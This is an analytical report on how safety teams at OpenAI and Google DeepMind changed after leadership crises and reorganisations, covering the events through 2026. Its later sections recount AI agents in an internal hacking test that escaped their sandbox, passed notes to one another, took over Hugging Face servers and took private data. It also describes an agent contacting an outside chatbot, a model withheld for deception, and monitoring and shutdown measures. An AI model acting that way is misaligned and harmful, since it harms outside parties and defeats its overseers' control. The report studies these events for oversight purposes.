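A lab can weaken its policies without changing its staff or leader. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic is on that list although its leader hasn't changed.

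It is much harder to observe whether anyone uses the power to delay a launch. A year without delays might mean that every model passed its tests, or that the safety staff had stopped objecting. When a company does postpone a launch, it may cite safety when the real cause was a technical problem. Outsiders who look only at release dates also miss risks inside the company, where employees may use a model for weeks before the public does. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess those risks before, rather than after, it gives staff wide access to a model.

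### What scorecards can measure

The index combines many kinds of evidence into one grade for each company. For the 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public information and the survey, which five of the companies returned. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

The grades are averages of the experts' judgements, and each expert decides how to weight the indicators, so small changes mean little. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the scores of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have changed by less than 0.1 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, and xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

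These larger movements are also hard to interpret. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company returned the institute's survey. Meta did not return it in December 2025 but did in 2026, while xAI did the reverse, so both companies moved in the direction one would expect from this indicator alone. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel.

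Meta's improvement may be real, since the Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety policy. But Meta still received an F for "existential safety", which includes technical safety research, and its higher overall grade is no evidence that it employed more safety researchers. The institute acknowledges that it depends on what companies choose to disclose and cannot verify their claims. Its index is more useful for tracking public promises than for measuring how many people or computers a company devotes to safety.

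### Classifying a reorganisation

News reports often say that a company has "disbanded" a safety team, which can mean several different things. Sorting reorganisations into the following types makes them easier to compare.

| Type | What the company did | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Reduced the number of safety staff, through dismissals or by not replacing people who left | Did anyone else take over the work? |
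| Relocated | Moved the team to another division without reducing its number | Did its duties or access to models change? |
| Renamed | Kept the people, tasks and boss but changed the name | Does the new name come with a new mission? |
| Merged under a research head | Put the team under the leader of a larger research group | Can safety staff still choose their projects and use their own computing power? |
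| Split among teams | Dissolved the team and gave its members places in several others | How many still work on safety? |

A reorganisation can belong to more than one type. OpenAI moved members of its superalignment team to other teams, but given the departures in the same months, this probably also counts as a cut. If there is too little evidence to choose a type, "unknown" is better than a guess based on the headline.

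It also helps to classify each case twice, at the announcement and a year later. A company might split up a team of 12 without dismissing anyone, but half of them might leave within months because they dislike their new jobs. The first classification would be "split among teams", and the second would add "cut".

The five types don't cover whether safety staff gained or lost authority, so that needs a separate entry. Suppose a lab dissolves a team of 12 evaluators and places them with the engineers who build its models. All 12 might continue the same tests and find problems earlier. Another lab might keep its evaluation team but let the head of product release models over the team's objections. Someone who counted only teams would report a loss at the first lab and no change at the second.

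## What happened to safety work at OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023?

In the months before its board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI was adding safety teams. On 5 July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team with four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, test whether they could trust it, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the work. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Some members came from an earlier alignment team. In October, OpenAI launched Preparedness, a team to evaluate catastrophic risks.

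The board above these teams was unusual. A nonprofit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, and most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in the business (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). Their main duty was to make sure that AGI was safe. They could dismiss the chief executive and could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would end Microsoft's right to use its technology from then on. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that the structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors. But it depended on managers keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

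### The five days

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. Investors objected, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it, but he signed the letter too. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

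McCauley, Sutskever and another director, Helen Toner, left the board. Sutskever also lost his team, Superalignment, although he officially stayed at OpenAI until May 2024. Sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said he had no access to the team's work after late November and played no part in directing it.

The lasting leadership changes were on the board above Altman and at the head of the alignment team below him. Comparing safety work before and after the crisis may show how it changes when the people best placed to overrule or argue with a chief executive lose their positions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned that the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience.

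### What the directors said under oath

The fullest account of the board's reasons came in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, also a founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable mission to enrich themselves.

Toner testified that the board had no single reason for dismissing Altman. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever also said he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from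 being destroyed, so his change of sides is poor evidence that he had stopped believing his accusations.

McCauley connected the dispute to safety more directly, saying there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board really oversaw the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI had announced less than two weeks before Altman's dismissal.

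Altman denied deceiving the directors. He testified about "misunderstandings" and a breakdown of trust, according to the summary in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

The court did not settle who was right. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. According to SecurityWeek, she had also told the lawyers early on that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. The witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Campbell was called by lawyers for Musk, who owns another.

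Toner, McCauley and Sutskever agree that they fired Altman because they did not trust what he told them, and that safety was one of the subjects on which they needed to trust him. The crisis is therefore a poor natural experiment for how a change of leadership affects safety work, because a dispute about overseeing the company's safety helped cause it.

### The end of Superalignment

The team kept working that winter, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But by spring it was losing people. William Saunders resigned in February. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information, and Pavel Izmailov, whom it had already moved off the team. Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe left the governance team, which worked on policy.

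Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. By Friday, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team. About 25 people still worked on the team, according to Kahn, and the company told them it would reassign them. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help it meet its safety goals, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit*. John Schulman, another cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment work.

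In a public explanation of his resignation, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time", that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in the previous few months. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike.

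Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They said they wanted to rely more on rigorously testing models in development and learning from the results, and less on theories about how to make future systems safe. If they meant this, closing Superalignment was partly a choice between kinds of safety research. Either way, the closure set back the kind that Sutskever and Leike thought most urgent.

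### A new safety committee

In late May, less than two weeks after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. The committee's job was to make recommendations on important safety and security decisions, while Superalignment had done research. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) nevertheless describes the committee as a new team with the same charge as the old one. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safeguards and then report to the full board. The company would then publish the recommendations it had adopted.

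Four directors led the committee: Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired the board. Five senior employees also sat on it, including Schulman and the head of Preparedness. As one of the committee's leaders, Altman was helping to oversee safety decisions for which he was responsible as chief executive. The committee gave some directors a regular reason to examine safety procedures, which could make them less dependent on what managers chose to tell them. But it could only recommend changes, and the previous board had accused Altman of withholding information.

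### Where the people and the work went

Goldman lists eight researchers who left after the May resignations. One was Schulman, the new scientific lead of the alignment work, who left within about three months. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that OpenAI lost almost half its AGI safety staff. He said the departures were not coordinated and described people "individually giving up".

AGI Readiness was the next team to close. Its staff studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and according to Campbell they worried especially about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. In October 2024 its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving after six years and that OpenAI was moving the team's members to other teams. The team's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team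 that Josh Achiam was building.

Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He said he was leaving because he wanted to be independent and to publish freely. He accepted that a company may restrict what its researchers publish, but the limits at OpenAI had become too much for him. OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company. Campbell said that members of the team could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she left because she found none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

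Lilian Weng left OpenAI in November 2024 after seven years. She was the vice president who ran Safety Systems, the group responsible for safeguards on current models. OpenAI kept the group, and Johannes Heidecke was leading it by December 2025. The company also kept its Preparedness team after moving the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024.

| Team | Main work | What OpenAI did in 2024 | Where staff and tasks went |
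|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling future AI systems | Dissolved it in May | About 25 people to other research teams; alignment research to Schulman, who left by August |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for AGI | Dissolved it in October | Economists to the chief economist, other staff to several teams, some projects to Mission Alignment |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Kept it but moved its head in July | Madry's safety duties to another team |
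| Safety Systems | Safeguards for current models | Kept it after its head left in November | Team stayed in place |

All four teams lost a leader that year. OpenAI kept the two that tested or protected the models it was about to sell and dissolved the two that focused mainly on systems that did not yet exist. Four teams are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the preference Altman and Brockman expressed in May.

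OpenAI defended its record in court in 2026, when Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its board, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there and that he had not seen the company put profit first. TechYes (2026) lists an alignment team among the groups he described, so alignment research had not disappeared. His figure also includes people who write rules for models' behaviour and investigate misuse, so it can't be compared with Kokotajlo's much narrower count. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he did not see that spring's events from inside the company.

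### Did the restored leadership cut safety work?

Altman had been back in charge for almost six months when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, so the timing is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's leaders could also have kept the team together, since they had about 25 researchers and a respected scientist, Schulman, to lead them.

The evidence about computing power is less clear. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to the promised fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but it routinely turned down the team's requests. Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after the crisis.

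Kahn's sources offer a simpler explanation for the refusals than revenge on Sutskever's team. They say Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Once he was gone, other teams could get computing power ahead of Superalignment even if Altman never ordered a cut. Revenge also seems less likely because of who handled the refusals. Bob McGrew, the vice president who passed them on, and Murati, who was involved in making them, were not newcomers Altman had brought in to replace his critics, and Murati had complained about Altman's honesty herself.

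The testimony described here includes no email or similar message in which Altman told colleagues to deny the team resources. Such a message would be very strong evidence that he punished the team. Its absence is weak evidence that he did not, because the trial concerned OpenAI's charitable status and the lawyers had little reason to look for such an order.

Salib argues that the departures show that OpenAI's leaders had changed their attitude to safety. He notes that Sutskever and Leike could have had prestigious jobs building more capable AI, so they were not trying to preserve an obsolete department to keep their careers. He also argues that people who thought AI might be catastrophic would be unlikely to leave the best place to make it safe unless the company had stopped supporting that work. He concludes that either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously or the people who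 left were deluded.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's leaders still believed in the danger but favoured tests of current models over research on future ones. Salib's argument also depends on OpenAI being the best place for safety research. Leike resumed his at Anthropic within weeks, so his departure may mean only that he expected better conditions there. Salib is more convincing when he says that a company should be slow to disband such a team only ten months after calling its work vital, whatever it had learned since.

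### Did the safety leaders' own exits empty the teams?

Superalignment lost its leaders when Sutskever and Leike left, but it still had 25 people, enough for a sizeable research group, when OpenAI closed it. Most of the departures that Goldman lists came after that, so they can't explain why OpenAI dissolved the team, though they help to explain why the work kept shrinking after May.

Leike's complaints suggest that management decisions helped cause the exits. If he left because of the shortage of computing power, his resignation was part of the decline in safety work rather than a separate explanation for it.

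Sutskever's case is harder to interpret. He said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, took this to suggest that he was leaving for personal reasons and not because of safety. But OpenAI was then making departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that the company had never used it. Employees leaving in May 2024 could not be sure of that, so friendly farewells from the period are weak evidence of why people left. Leike's criticism is stronger evidence, because he had reason to think it could cost him money.

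### Had the decline begun before the crisis?

Several people said the trouble began before November 2023. Kokotajlo said that his worries about OpenAI's culture predated the crisis and that he had already considered leaving. Leike wrote that safety had been losing ground to products "over the past years". One of Kahn's six sources insisted that Superalignment had been short of computing power from the start. This source disagreed with the other five, but the two accounts are compatible, since a problem that "worsened" after the crisis must have existed before it.

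However, OpenAI created two safety teams in four months in 2023, which a company that was simply losing interest in safety would not have done. It may have created them because some of its leaders cared a great deal about safety while others controlled the computing power. On this reading, Sutskever had won the creation of Superalignment but had not yet obtained the resources for it when he lost his influence.

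The computing budgets could test this idea, but Superalignment was only 19 weeks old when the board fired Altman and had been through just one or two quarterly budgets. Even someone with OpenAI's internal figures would struggle to tell a downward trend from the slow start of a new team.

In Kokotajlo's account, the decline began before the crisis, but the crisis was decisive. He said that the removal of the safety-minded directors "sealed the deal" and that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been consolidating power since then, though he admitted he could not see what happened behind the scenes. This is the most plausible explanation of what happened to Superalignment. The conflict over priorities predated the crisis, and the team might have lost resources under the old board as well. But in the crisis the team lost its strongest advocate and the directors most likely to object, and OpenAI's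 leaders then chose to dissolve the team instead of replacing its heads.

The link to the crisis is much weaker for the AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI closed eleven months later. Brundage had been one of the first employees to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, and he said he was leaving because he could have more impact outside the company, where he would be more independent and freer to publish. By then OpenAI had more than doubled its staff and had just raised $6.6 billion, and either change could have shifted its priorities even without the crisis.

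## Did OpenAI's later reorganisations weaken safety work or only move it?

After closing two safety teams in 2024, OpenAI still had Safety Systems, which protected its current models, and Preparedness, which tested them for catastrophic risks. It reorganised both in the summer of 2026. That summer its models also broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI twice paused training on some of its most advanced models to improve their safeguards. Altman was chief executive throughout, so the leadership changes were among the people below him who ran the safety work.

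Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had already stepped down as head of Preparedness in April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, but OpenAI kept the team.

### The end of Mission Alignment

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". OpenAI called Mission Alignment "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, so it was not an alignment team despite its name. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* treats it as the apparent successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment had about 25 people and did technical research. Counting the two closures as the same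 kind of loss therefore exaggerates the decline in alignment research.

Closing Mission Alignment may still have ended some useful work. When OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness in October 2024, it moved some of that team's projects to Mission Alignment. Sixteen months later those projects needed a new team again, and it is unclear whether any of Mission Alignment's seven employees continued them.

Achiam's new role lasted about five months. On 7 July he told colleagues that he would leave later that month, after nearly nine years at the company. He gave no single specific reason. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) adds that OpenAI named no replacement.

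In *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, Chang (2026) reported on 9 July that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. This was very probably Achiam, whose job combined safety and policy and who had told colleagues two days earlier that he was leaving. "Safety chief" would better describe Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, but the news that he was also leaving did not come out until 10 July.

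### One head for safety and research

WIRED, which broke that news, reported that Heidecke's departure followed a reorganisation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. She had been head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

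In the memo, Chen explained the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, which increased the demands on safety staff. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke's work had covered both alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. The merger therefore put two quite different kinds of safety work under a research manager.

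Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the merger lowered the safety head's rank, because OpenAI had not said whom Heidecke reported to. Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint. Given the order of events, the reorganisation may have been a reason for Heidecke to leave, but his departure probably didn't cause it, unless he had privately told his managers much earlier that he planned to leave.

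Two more people with safety or ethics roles left that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the recent changes mainly to a new business strategy. The sales and operations departures make it less likely that OpenAI was singling out safety leaders, but the new strategy could still leave safety teams with less influence.

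### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, the company gave responsibility for biological risks, cyberattacks and other dangers to senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned share listing. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness only since February, moved to other work, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, explained that the change might matter, even though nobody appeared to have lost a job, because no single team now had a full view of the risks.

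OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI systems to help build better ones. All of them reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports that the company said it had made only one leadership change. When Constantin added the denial on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

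Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks and a change in the leadership of Preparedness. Neither describes an end to the testing.

They disagree about whether the people who do the tests still form a team. OpenAI's statement doesn't make this clear. The three leaders who report to Jain could share staff and plans, or they could run separate departments that rarely meet. Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems, so she has less time for catastrophic risks than a dedicated head would. An organisation chart would help to settle the question, and so would knowing who combines the results from the three areas.

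Someone needs to combine the teams' results because abilities can be more dangerous in combination. A model that is good at both hacking and AI research might be able to break into a lab's computers and use them to improve itself, a danger that two separate teams could each overlook. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could combine the results, since it makes recommendations across all these risks, but it depends on the evidence the teams bring to it.

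OpenAI seems to have continued at least its testing of cyber abilities. On 7 August, about a week after the supposed closure, it concluded that its unreleased Astra models might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety policy. Much of the testing may have taken place before the reorganisation, and the finding is little evidence about work on biological risks. But it is unlikely, given this finding, that OpenAI had stopped looking for catastrophic dangers. According to the Financial Times, the company split Preparedness among other teams, while OpenAI maintains that the team no longer had its own head but kept its work. Neither account establishes a cut in staff.

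### The attack on Hugging Face

By then OpenAI was dealing with a much more public safety problem. In July its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they could use Artifactory, an internal service for installing software. Agents left notes for one another there and exploited flaws in the service to get online.

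The test made this behaviour more likely because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't find a solution looked for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, where they took over servers and obtained some private data.

The following dates show how the incident overlapped with the reorganisation.

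| Date in 2026 | Incident | Safety organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | Heidecke leads Safety Systems |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repairs Artifactory after an outage, and agents get back online | Achiam announces his departure |
| 10 July | Agents find and share Hugging Face login credentials | WIRED reports the merger and Heidecke's departure |
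| 11–12 July | Agents take control of Hugging Face servers | |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role | |
| End of July | | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |

The merger cannot have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. The merger also probably did not cause the missed warnings of May and June, which came while Heidecke was still in charge. But OpenAI made the disputed change at Preparedness after learning what its models had done, although it may have planned the change earlier.

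Poor communication contributed to the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff who responded to the June alert traced it to agents using the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The company had built monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

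### Training pauses and a shelved model

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its advanced models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

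Safety work also gained computing power. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's earlier promise to give Superalignment a fifth of the company's computing power.

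Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI also says that it moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Both accounts describe more resources for safety work, but without amounts, outsiders can't compare the gain with what the safety teams had before July.

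A second incident tested the new system on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI had said in August that responders should halt an activity if they could not dismiss an alert of the highest severity within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, responders missed the target by about two hours.

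OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It also built *Control Room*, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system would have saved little time in September if the staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

During that pause, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September) says that, according to Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

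OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch because of alignment results is the best evidence that safety work still had influence after the merger. It is unclear whether Jain could have stopped the release herself or was explaining her superiors' decision. The commercial loss may also have been modest, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### New reviews before and after training

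OpenAI also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

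In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment. During internal deployment, employees use it for ordinary work, and it may have access to the internet, the company's source code and staff messages. External deployment is release to customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

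The review before employees get access is an important addition that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can still override the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A chief executive could therefore release a model despite a bad review, unless the board intervened.

### Did the incident or the new leaders cause the tightening?

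The new safety structure and the Hugging Face attack both came shortly before the August pause, so the timing alone does not show which led to it. The new measures suggest it was the attack, because they addressed what had gone wrong. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, after agents had reached the internet through one. It extended monitoring to the kind of test it had left unmonitored, and wrote clearer rules on who could stop a run, because on-call staff had let suspicious activity continue. The second pause began on the day of the second incident, and no new safety leader had just taken over.

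OpenAI names Astra's hacking ability as a separate cause of the tightening. Its April 2025 safety policy already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. The same rule would have applied if Heidecke had stayed, so this part of the tightening probably did not depend on Glaese or Jain.

A company's response depends on more than the incident itself. After the outage in early July, OpenAI repaired Artifactory and resumed its hacking tests within days. After the attack on Hugging Face, it held back its largest training run. By then it knew more about what the agents were doing, but it had also harmed another company and had to explain itself in public. Embarrassment and the risk of legal trouble may have strengthened the case for a pause.

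The new leaders may also have influenced how strict the response was. Glaese's authority over both research and safety could have made it easier to halt experiments. Showing that the leaders had this influence would require records of a disagreement that she or Jain settled in favour of a longer pause or a stricter rule. Without such evidence, the incident and Astra's test results explain the tightening better than the change of leadership does. The reorganisation seems to have had other causes, mainly faster releases and a new business strategy. OpenAI could therefore lose experienced safety leaders and devote more resources to safety in the same summer.

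### Should safety teams report to a head of research?

The Hugging Face incident is an argument for the merger. The danger arose in research, mostly from a model OpenAI never intended to release. Research experiments can also be much larger than ordinary use. In one, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A safety group that mainly checks finished products would see such risks late or not at all. A manager responsible for both research and safety can require monitoring from the first day of an experiment and make sure researchers' warnings reach the security staff.

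Joint leadership may also help safety researchers get computing power, which Superalignment struggled to obtain after Sutskever lost his influence. A vice president of research is in a better position to argue for it. Glaese led alignment work before the merger, so OpenAI put its safety teams under someone with experience in safety research.

The main objection to the merger is that it creates a conflict of interest. If Glaese has to deliver better models quickly, she has a reason to doubt an inconvenient safety result, even if she takes the risks seriously. She can also settle a dispute between the two sides before Altman or the board hears of it, whereas they would be more likely to hear of it if safety had a separate head. aidatumpoint argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left, and singles out Chen's remark about faster training. If speed is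 the reason for the merger, the managers responsible for that speed now also supervise the people who may need to slow it down.

The June alert also supports this objection, because the on-call staff knew about the message board and still let the test run. Better communication would not have been enough if they were reluctant to interrupt colleagues' work. They may have needed a manager with no stake in the test, or a rule that made stopping the default, such as the 30-minute limit that OpenAI introduced in August.

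Putting safety teams under a research head makes more sense for alignment teams, which have to work with the people who train a model to change how it learns, than for a catastrophic-risk evaluation team, whose findings may be a reason not to release the model. OpenAI could keep both groups close to research and still let the evaluators report dangerous results directly to the board's safety committee, without first persuading Glaese or Chen.

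## What did the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind do to safety work?

When Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, it had three groups working on different kinds of AI safety. DeepMind's alignment researchers studied how to control future systems. Responsible AI teams in Google Research, the division that included Brain, studied bias and social harm. A third group, Responsible Innovation, belonged to neither laboratory and reviewed Google's products against the company's ethical principles.

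### Safety work before the merger

Google's ethics researchers had been struggling for more than two years before the merger. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team until Google pushed out Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, during a dispute over fairness research. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, reports that more than a dozen current and former employees called this a turning point.

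Marian Croak, who took over responsible AI research that February, promised to double the ethics staff. But Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru's and Mitchell's work, resigned in April.

In January 2023, Google laid off at least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance. By that spring, staff responsible for the ethics of new products said Google had told them not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. One former employee who had asked to work on fairness said managers objected because it interfered with "real work". The company said responsible AI remained a top priority.

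Jen Gennai had set up Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after helping to write the company's AI Principles, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Her team had to review research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, but two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were otherwise almost entirely voluntary. In December 2022, soon after Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Gennai told her team that a product might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85 per cent instead of 99.

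The following March, members of Gennai's team concluded that Google's chatbot, Bard, was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled the team members. She replied that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

Bloomberg published its investigation on 19 April 2023, the day before Google announced the merger, so it describes how things stood just beforehand. However, the 18 current and former workers who spoke to its reporters were probably unhappier than most of their colleagues.

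DeepMind's two alignment teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff in 2022, not counting a separate team for strategy and governance. One, led by Rohin Shah, ran many small projects. The other, led by Geoffrey Irving, looked for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, for example by having the systems criticise one another's answers. By early 2023, before the merger, the researchers were also developing tests for dangerous abilities, a form of catastrophic-risk evaluation.

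### Who gained control

The merger put Demis Hassabis in charge of Brain's researchers as well as his own. According to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023), Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI and research work, became chief scientist and no longer managed large teams. Koray Kavukcuoglu headed a new board overseeing the combined lab's research. Shane Legg, a DeepMind cofounder who later became the alignment team's executive sponsor, was one of five people choosing the board's members.

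DeepMind's alignment researchers kept the same chief executive after the merger and had an ally in senior leadership. The responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research under James Manyika, while Brain's model builders moved to Google DeepMind.

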